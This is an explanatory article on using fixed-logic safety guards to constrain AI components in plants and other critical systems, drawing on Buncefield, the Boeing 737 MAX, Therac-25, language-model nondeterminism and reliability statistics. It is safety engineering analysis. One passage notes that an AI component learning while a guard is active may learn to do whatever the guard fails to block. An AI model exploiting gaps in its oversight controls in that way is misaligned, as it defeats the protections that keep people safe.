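# Deterministic safety controls for probabilistic AI in critical systems

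## How critical systems are kept safe and where AI enters them

Deterministic safety controls are devices and programs with fixed logic that stop a machine, or keep it within limits, before it can do harm. Engineers have long used them on equipment in refineries, power stations, railways and waterworks, where a failure can kill people or cut off an essential service. Since 2022, a few chemical and gas plants have also let AI components control some of that equipment. An AI component's behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, so nobody can predict what it will do in every situation. One proposal is to let the AI component act within limits enforced by the simpler deterministic controls, with people setting those limits instead of approving each action.

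Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. A 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contrasts it with office computing. An office can usually reboot a malfunctioning server, but a plant often can't, because its process runs continuously and stopping it may require days or weeks of planning. OT equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary computers.

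### The layers of control

A simple plant might have one storage tank and one pump that fills it with petrol. A gauge measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a set point (the level the operators want) and speeds up or slows down the pump. This arrangement is called a control loop. Larger plants have many control loops, some nested so that the output of one becomes the set point of another. According to NIST, loop cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

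Engineers commonly sort the equipment into levels using the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, use this model in joint guidance with partners in five other countries to show where AI is already deployed or might soon be.

| Level | At the tank | Established and potential AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level gauge, pump, inlet valve | Source of data for training models |
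| 1: local controllers | The small industrial computer that runs the loop | Lightweight models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The control-room screen where an operator reads the level and changes the set point | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Records of past fillings, maintenance plans | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
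| 4 and 5: business networks | Orders, deliveries, invoices | Language models and AI agents for business workflows, analysis of plant data |

In a refinery, a distributed control system (DCS) supervises the local controllers and coordinates them across the single site. Pipelines and power grids, whose equipment lies far apart, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A control centre polls the remote sites at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new set points when needed.

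### The separate safety system

Unlike everything in the table, which serves to keep the plant running, the safety system serves to stop it. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and in the traditional design it shares nothing with the ordinary controls, so a fault in them cannot disable it. At the tank, it consists of a second level switch above the normal maximum, a simple logic unit, and a valve that shuts the inlet line. Some newer products let the safety system and the ordinary controls communicate, although NIST notes that the safety part must still meet its own standard.

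An accident in England shows why the separation matters and how it can fail. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol into Tank 912 at a depot in Hemel Hempstead. According to the British regulators' account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the tank's automatic gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning. It kept showing the same level while the petrol rose, and because all three of the tank's alarms depended on that reading, none of them could sound. An independent high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves automatically, but it failed too. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The supplier had not told the installer this, and the installer's staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the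 vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring over 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days.

Three alarms that rely on one gauge count as one protection, because all three can fail if the gauge does. *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand's lectures on the engineering standards, counts a layer of protection as independent only if its designers can show that no common cause could disable it along with another layer. The Buncefield switch was independent of the gauge in this sense, but it did not work, and nobody had noticed.

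### Safety functions and how often they fail

The switch, its logic and its valve carry out a safety function, an action that must happen to prevent a particular harm. Here the action is to shut the inlet valve when the petrol reaches the high-level mark. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, ties every safety function to one specific hazardous event and to a safe state, a condition that operators can put the system into and safely leave it in.

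For the tank, the safe state is a closed valve and a stopped pump. Rausand points out that some equipment has a safe state only as long as something continues to control it. An aircraft at cruising altitude cannot be made safe by shutting it down, and neither can a ship that must hold its position over a wellhead with its thrusters.

A safety function can fail in two ways. It may act when there is no danger, which is called a spurious trip and, at the tank, interrupts a delivery. It may also fail to act when the level really is too high. The probability of failure on demand measures this second kind of failure. It is the chance that the function does not work when it is needed, and IEC 61508 uses it to define four safety integrity levels (SILs).

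| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | In words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |

These bands apply to low-demand functions, which Rausand defines as those that have to act no more than once a year and no more than twice per proof test, the periodic check for hidden faults. For functions that have to act more often, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

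HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts that, after the Buncefield fire, investigators asked for high-integrity protection against overfilling and a systematic assessment of safety integrity levels across the industry. But equipment achieves its designed reliability only if it is properly maintained. The switch on Tank 912 was missing its padlock, which made it almost certain to fail on demand, whatever reliability it was designed for.

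### What makes an AI component probabilistic

Conventional safety equipment also involves chance, which engineers express as a probability of failure on demand. They can estimate how often a high-level switch will fail because its correct behaviour has been written down. An AI component usually has no such specification. Its developers train a model on examples, and its behaviour follows from them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, lists the lack of an advance specification among the problems of verifying such systems. Developers can instead report how often the model was right on a set of test cases.

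Suppose an AI component has learned to run the pump from two years of the tank's records. It will probably handle an ordinary delivery well, since the records contain many of them. But the records may include no stuck gauge and no delivery at twice the usual rate, and in those conditions the model's output is a guess that nobody has checked. According to ISO/IEC's experts, a model is incorrect where its training data miss important cases. Adding more ordinary data can make this worse by pulling the model towards common conditions and away from rare but real ones. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, describes how a system in novel conditions may do nothing, repeat an earlier response, fall back on a brittle routine or behave erratically. Accuracy can also decline without any dramatic event. If the plant changes its process, the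 new data no longer resemble the old and the model becomes less accurate, an effect known as model drift.

An AI model can be probabilistic without behaving randomly. A trained model that no longer learns will often give the same output every time it receives the same input, and it is probabilistic only in the sense that it is right some proportion of the time. But engineers usually build randomness into large language models, which generate text in answer to a prompt, so the same question can produce two different answers.

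### AI in control of a plant

The agencies' table roughly follows this divide. Predictive models appear at levels 0 to 3, near the process, while language models appear mostly in the business layers, and the agencies advise against using them for safety decisions. In most of the listed uses, a model makes a prediction and a person decides how to respond. Newer products with AI agents may still leave the decision to a person. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (September 2026) describes a system that detects production problems and helps staff resolve them.

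Some plants have gone further. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a purification tower about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not fully solved the problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes how an AI component took over. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and used it to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves its score by trial and error. Engineers then examined the model's control actions and trained it further when they could not explain its behaviour. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.

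The model got direct control only after that. In early 2022 it ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification, the first reported case of AI directly controlling a chemical plant's outputs. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption the following year. It has now worked for more than four years, and the tower uses about 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The model works within the limits set by the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (fixed rules that block or stop equipment in dangerous conditions), which remain active, and operators can switch it off.

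Controlling one tower level is a narrow, carefully chosen task. Yokogawa has since deployed several coordinated agents of this kind at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to World Energy's *Yokogawa Deploys Multiple Autonomous Control AI Agents at Aramco Facility* (2025).

ISO/IEC's report classifies AI by how close it comes to the safety functions. At level A the AI is part of the safety system. At level B developers use AI only while building the safety system. At level C the AI stays outside but can affect a safety function indirectly, and at level D sufficient segregation rules out any effect. The ENEOS model seems to belong at C, because the interlocks have to act more often if it fails to hold the level steady. With enough extra demands, a safety function would leave low-demand mode, and the bands in the table above would no longer describe it. Level A is contentious.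 Some safety standards forbid AI there, and guidance is still being written. The part of ISO/IEC's new specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, that will give worked examples was at the committee-draft stage in April 2026.

### Who decides, and when

Running the tank takes decisions on two time scales. A tactical decision, such as slowing the pump, is a choice of the next action in a running process, made within milliseconds to minutes. A strategic decision sets goals, limits and conditions of use before an operation or between operations. For the tank, strategic decisions include how full it may get and whether it may fill overnight with one person on duty.

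A person is in the loop if each action needs their approval, on the loop if they supervise and may intervene, and out of the loop if they take no part in individual actions. The ENEOS operators were in the loop during the six months when they typed in settings by hand, and they are now on the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen's example of an out-of-the-loop task is balancing loads in an electricity grid within milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to react. They add a fourth arrangement, human-in-command, in which people define the goals and safety limits and the AI operates only within them.

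The ordinary controller at the tank already changes the pump's speed without a human in the loop. According to NIST's guide, human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but people may be unable to act as quickly as some processes require. Plants have dealt with this by leaving the fast decisions to fixed logic, and using a learned component to make them is new.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should stop evaluating AI by the loop terms, because a person's position relative to a decision matters less than how much control people keep over the whole system. An operator who must approve forty pump commands a minute, for example, is in the loop but has very little control.

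### The proposal

A contributor to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, argues that people must leave the "tactical security loop" because responders to a cyberattack now have seconds where they once had days or months. Fixed controls must then constrain the probabilistic AI that replaces them, the contributor says. This argument is about defending networks and does not automatically apply to physical equipment such as pumps and valves. For that equipment, the proposal consists of three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others.

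1. The AI component may act only within enforced limits. At the tank, it may set any pump speed that keeps the petrol below a fixed mark.
2. Fixed logic outside the AI component enforces those limits. This separate control, the guard, checks the component's actions or the state of the tank, and can block or override the component.
3. People set the limits and do not approve single actions. They keep the strategic decisions and give up the tactical ones. This rules out a person in the loop, but it leaves open whether anyone stays on the loop to watch, as the operators at ENEOS still do.

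## What "deterministic" means and why it does not mean safe

Engineers use "deterministic" for at least five different properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others. Supporters of the proposal describe the guard as deterministic, and people can easily take that to mean "safe".

| Property | At the tank | How it can hold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability: the same input always gives the same output | The same level reading always leads to the same pump speed | A trained model that no longer learns can repeat itself exactly, although nobody wrote its rules, proved anything about it or limited the speeds it asks for, and a busy computer may delay its answer |
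| Guaranteed timing: the output always arrives by a deadline | The controller sends a pump speed every 100 milliseconds | A program can send a randomly chosen speed punctually |
| Explicit rules: people wrote the logic and can read it | "Above nine metres, stop the pump" | A hand-written planning program may try random delivery schedules until it finds a good one, so its answer and running time change from run to run |
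| Proof against a specification | Engineers have proved that the control program never crashes | The proof covers only crashes, and the program may still answer late or pick a dangerous speed |
| Bounded output: the output stays within a fixed range | The pump cannot exceed its motor's top speed | The limit holds even if a random number generator sets the speed |

A high-level switch has most of these properties, so the engineers who install one rarely need to tell them apart. An AI component can have one of these properties without the others.

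### A fixed function that nobody can list

A neural network calculates its output from its inputs and a large set of learned numbers called weights. If the weights don't change after training, the network is a fixed function, like a very long formula. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, points out that a standard language model does not explore random paths internally. Given the same text, weights and arithmetic, it goes through the same steps in the same order.

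Yet nobody can list everything such a function will do. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20 passages of just 20 tokens, or about 9.5 × 10^93. The possible prompts are just as numerous, and developers can test only a tiny share of them. A model that runs a pump from a few sensor readings has far fewer possible inputs, but even if engineers listed all its outputs, they wouldn't know which were wrong without a specification.

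Repeatability helps after something has gone wrong, because engineers can replay the event and look for the cause. It doesn't make the original error less harmful. A network that responds badly to a stuck gauge will do so every time the gauge sticks in the same way.

### Why a language model varies at zero temperature

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, z. The software around the model converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token with a pseudo-random number. A setting known as temperature, T, controls how much the draw matters:

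p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a 45% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 2, 64% at 1 and 87% at 0.5. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software usually takes the token with the highest score instead of choosing at random. On a shared server, the same prompt often still produces different answers, even though removing the random choice should make them identical.

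The variation starts with rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

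The order changes because servers process many users' requests together. A server groups whatever requests it has at that moment into a batch, and the chip divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes (*LLM-42*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in a September 2025 post, quoted by Willison (2025), that the main cause is that the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The company disputed an older explanation, that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

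These differences usually amount to a few units in the last stored digit, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), and most have no effect on the text. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference this small can reverse their ranking. The model then chooses a different token, and everything after it may change.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's output. They ran the same text through a small language model twice on its own and found no difference in 32,640 token choices. Running it in a batch of 32 changed 62 choices (0.19%), all of them near-ties. That rate is low per token, but answers contain many tokens, and in their tests on maths word problems, 53.8% of complete answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Special training reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy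 by between 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points.

Operators can remove this source of variation if they accept slower or more demanding computation. Comparing number formats, the same researchers counted 320 changed choices with a coarse 16-bit format and none with a 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and computation. Another remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It can halve the speed, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving systems have begun to adopt it. The type and number of chips can also change a model's answers, so an operator who wants exact repetition has to keep the hardware the same too.

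Testers can easily miss variation caused by batch size. With texts of 512 tokens, one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's models showed no variation at any batch size tested. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half of the steps. A tester who used only the longer texts would have concluded that the system was deterministic.

An agent that reads live data may act differently tomorrow even if its model always gives the same output for the same input. Hydari and Iqbal list changed databases, failed tools and model updates among the causes of variation that no temperature setting can remove.

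### Fixed logic on hardware that fails

A guard built from simple written rules doesn't sample at random or process inputs in batches. But it runs on chips, switches and valves that break at random, which is why safety integrity levels are expressed as probabilities. A rule to close the inlet valve at nine metres has no effect if the chip running it has failed.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), dealt with a fault of this kind when it reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX. A failure inside a single integrated circuit could have made a flight control computer send wrong commands to the aircraft's tail, and the pilots would have had to react in time. The FAA considered this extremely unlikely. The two crashes that led to the review began instead with a bad sensor reading, to which the software responded as programmed.

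### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Close to a stall, when the wings are about to lose lift, the pilot's control column would have felt lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. MCAS monitored the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

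MCAS was deterministic in several senses. People wrote its rules, the same readings led to the same command, and no single command could move the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees. However, it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could counter it with their electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

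On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air aircraft. The new one read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the next two flights. On the first, to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times. After about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain used the cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand from then on and landed safely. The captain's written report didn't mention the stabiliser's movements or the cutout switches.

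The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air Flight 610. The captain held altitude by countering each MCAS command with enough nose-up trim, then handed control to the first officer without explaining the difficulty. The first officer trimmed too little, so each new command left the stabiliser further out of position. By the end he was pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force, above the 75 that US rules allow, but the aircraft kept descending and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

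On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. In their final report, quoted by Flightradar24, the Ethiopian investigators gave the software's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. US and French investigators did not dispute Boeing's role but believed that pilot error had also contributed, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

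The limit on each command gave little protection. Boeing originally set it at 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees of nose-down stabiliser movement. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed. KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests of a malfunction had covered only the 0.6-degree movement. At the new limit, two uncorrected commands were enough to move the stabiliser to its full nose-down position. Boeing had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because it assumed that pilots would fully correct each activation.

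The MCAS software did what its designers had asked for, so checking the code against its specification would not have caught the flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in that kind of verification. They trace the accidents to wrong or missing requirements, and call MCAS a "typical (but egregious)" example because Boeing had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

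This is strong evidence against trusting software merely because its rules are fixed, but weaker evidence against guards, because MCAS was not a guard. It moved the stabiliser itself, and no independent control limited the total movement it could command. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts an electric nose-down command, but Boeing designed the MAX so that this did not work while MCAS was active. The cutout switches did work on the flight from Denpasar, once the pilots understood what was happening.

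Boeing repaired the aircraft largely by adding more fixed rules. According to the FAA, MCAS now ignores the sensors if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. It must also stop while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft with the column alone. A new monitor compares the two flight control computers and can shut down a wrong command, including one caused by the chip fault. With these changes, a safe landing no longer depends on how quickly the pilots react to such a failure.

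### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, relied on software to block dangerous beams. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that could block them whatever the software did.

Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, describes what happened in an opinion piece for C4ISRNET, a defence news site. Patients developed severe radiation burns. Hospitals dismissed the idea that the machine was at fault, and the manufacturer insisted that an overdose was impossible. By the time investigators found several safety-critical faults in the software, the machine had given six overdoses, three of them fatal.

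The earlier machines had the same kind of fault, but their interlocks could stop the beam before it hurt anyone, so the software appeared more reliable than it was. When the manufacturer removed the interlocks, the fault could injure a patient.

The machine also required an operator to confirm its actions. It often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator could press P to proceed. Because these messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times during a real malfunction and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. The confirmation step could not protect anyone because operators had no way to tell a dangerous stop from a meaningless one.

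The Therac-25's software was conventional code with no learned component, so the overdoses are evidence that fixed logic is not safe in itself. The earlier machines, however, provide some of the better evidence for the proposal. Their interlocks prevented harm from a software fault that nobody knew about, and a guard would have to do the same for an AI component's unknown errors. But a control that works unnoticed can come to seem unnecessary. If a plant doesn't record how often its guard intervenes, its engineers could make the same mistake as the Therac-25's designers and remove it.

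### Is the contrast misplaced?

Some critics think the contrast between deterministic and probabilistic systems is the wrong focus. Dickerson, writing in C4ISRNET, accepts that openly probabilistic behaviour is new in high-stakes settings, but argues that AI is "not different in the ways that matter most". It is still software inside a larger system of people, processes and machines, and engineers have studied for decades how such systems fail. Hydari and Iqbal would ask where variation can enter and which variation matters for the task, rather than whether a model is stochastic. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that safety belongs to a whole system in its environment, which is why, they note, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself.

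The two accident histories support these critics' point that determinism is very little evidence of safety. But after the 737 MAX crashes, engineers could read the rules that MCAS had followed, identify the bad ones and rewrite them, whereas a neural network has no such list. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that to show a component meets its specification, engineers largely need to understand how it works in every circumstance, which is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". If they can give only weak assurance for one component, another has to compensate, such as a guard whose checks they can assure strongly. Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on adjustments to the AI model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

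### The property the proposal needs

For the proposal to work, the guard has to be small, explicit, checkable and independent of the AI component, which doesn't have to be deterministic in any of the five senses. At the tank, the guard could be a single rule that closes the inlet valve when the high-level switch trips.

Engineers can check every combination of inputs to a rule that small. The rule is also explicit, so operators and regulators can question the limit it sets. This matters because the worst error in MCAS was in what Boeing designed it to do. The checks have to cover the whole chain from switch to valve, including how long the valve takes to close and how much petrol arrives in the meantime. They also have to continue after installation, since the switch on Tank 912 didn't work even though it was simple and separate from the gauge.

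The guard needs its own sensor and valve to be independent, like a traditional safety system. The AI component must not be able to change the rule, supply the reading the rule depends on, or reopen the valve after the guard has closed it.

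## What testing can show about an AI component and what a separate guard adds

The reliability argument for putting a guard around an AI component rests on three premises. The first is that some functions in critical systems must fail so rarely that no feasible amount of testing can show they meet the requirement. The second is that a simple guard can justify more confidence than a large learned component. The third is that the guard and the component will seldom fail together. Engineers have debated all three for decades, mostly for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and most of their objections apply to AI with little change.

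### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose a component fails with probability p each time it does a task, and engineers watch it do the task n times without a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^n

By convention, engineers rule out any value of p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the largest value they cannot rule out is

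p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the component fails less than once in 100 tasks. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or about 1.6% for 300 trials.

The developers of an AI component would need 30,000 deliveries without an overfill to show that it overfills the petrol tank in fewer than one delivery in 10,000. A tank that gets three deliveries a week would take about 192 years to receive that many.

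For equipment that runs continuously, each hour of operation counts as a trial. The usual target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that a system meets the target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit.

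In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

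Littlewood and Strigini got a similar result from a different question. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a system should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. Evaluators therefore need to observe a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more, unless they already had good reasons to trust the system.

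Repairing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures, and any repair may introduce a new fault. Retraining an AI component makes the problem worse because it can change every weight in the network, so a clean record may be weak evidence about the next version.

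The trials also have to resemble real use, including its faults, because a year of ordinary deliveries shows nothing about how the component handles a stuck gauge. More varied tests help only somewhat. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider that tests of accuracy, input diversity and neural coverage (how much of the network the tests activate) give limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

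### Fleets, simulators and earlier evidence

People often overstate this first premise. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that others credit them with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They never set one, and they think it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system.

Many safety functions need much less reliability than an aircraft does. A function at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 is allowed to fail once in 100 demands, and 300 trials without a failure are enough to support that. Some AI components also replace people who make many mistakes. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the existing risk.

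For stricter targets, developers can collect evidence from a fleet. A million vehicles that each drive for 3,000 hours together accumulate the three billion hours. However, most of this evidence arrives only after the public has started to use the vehicles, and it counts towards a single total only while they all run the same software in similar conditions. A good record can also end suddenly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

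Simulation can shorten testing for slow processes. If a system makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that their aircraft-level target needs only 1.3 years of testing. At one decision an hour, it needs about 32 years, which a thousand computers working in parallel would now reduce to less than 12 days. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so simulating them at that speed saves no time. The tower at ENEOS is adjusted about every 15 minutes, which is much closer to the pace of the slow processes.

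But when tests are easy to run, confidence depends more on whether the test equipment is trustworthy and judges the results correctly, according to Littlewood and Strigini. If engineers build the simulator for an AI component from the same plant records they use to train it, the simulator and the training data may lack the same rare events, and even a billion test runs without a failure would not reveal the gap.

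Developers can also point to their record with similar products. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nobody had a prior opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Combining such a record with tests gives more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini did not find the improvement dramatic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the main safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate such high reliability.

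The first premise therefore holds for fast, continuous control where one failure can kill many people. It is much weaker for a slow process with a modest target, so a developer who proposes a guard there needs another reason.

### Why a simple guard can earn more trust

One objection to the second premise is that nobody can test a guard for a billion hours either. Engineers also cannot just multiply the failure probabilities of two programs. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both would fail on the same demand once in a million only if their failures were independent, and experiments suggest that they are not.

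In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, treat it as well known that the probability of failing together can't be found by simply multiplying the individual failure probabilities.

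Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for one kind of pair. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The main one ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults. The second was hard-wired and much simpler, so claiming that it had no faults was at least conceivable.

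Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different kind of probability for each channel. p_A is the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a given demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The argument then takes four steps.

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
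3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. Knowing it says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular one, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is an upper bound:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that B has a fault. Both then fail on at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of demands, or one in 100,000. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support the figure for A. Showing a rate of one in 100,000 by testing alone would take about 300,000 such trials.

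The weak point is p_B, because assessors have to judge it from how simple the guard is, whether anyone has proved its logic correct and how thoroughly engineers have checked it. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admitted that nobody had experience of estimating them. Littlewood had been less hopeful in 1993, when he and Strigini wrote that the set of problems for which proofs give almost complete assurance "is now empty". In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still complained that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

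### What the bound takes for granted

Perfection here means that the guard never allows the harm it is there to prevent. Meeting its written specification is not enough, so a guard with a specification as flawed as that of MCAS on the 737 MAX would be imperfect even if it worked as specified. If a single test of the finished guard reveals a failure, Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must replace the whole channel, because they can no longer call it possibly perfect.

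For simplicity, the bound leaves out hardware faults, so it would not have covered the missing padlock at Buncefield. Engineers have to add the probability that a switch or valve is broken.

Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, either. To account for this uncertainty, Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule from Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor might be 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too. Multiplying the claims puts the pair's probability of failure per demand below 1 in 100 million. Adding the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 15%, so the assessor has 85% confidence in the combined claim.

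Unlike a conventional program, an AI component that learns by trial and error while the guard is active may learn to do whatever the guard fails to block. The bound can still hold, because it already assumes that an imperfect guard fails whenever the AI component does. But engineers must measure p_A after training has stopped. If the component keeps learning in service, the measured value applies only to an earlier version.

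Aviation already uses a related arrangement, in which a simple monitor watches a complex channel that runs all the time. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggest that a system can reach the highest assurance level, A, with a main channel built only to level C if its monitor is built to level A. This is a close precedent for the proposal, although a level C channel is still conventional software that people specified and checked.

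### When one cause defeats both

The numbers are most sensitive to the third premise. Suppose an AI component takes one unsafe action a year, and the guard fails once in every 1,000 demands because its switch or valve is sometimes broken. If these events are independent, the expected rate is 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe actions have a cause that also defeats the guard. For example, both may rely on the same stuck gauge. Those actions always lead to an accident, and the guard stops all but one in 1,000 of the rest:

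0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051 accidents a year

That is one accident in about 20 years. The 5% is only an illustration, but the table shows that much smaller shares matter too.

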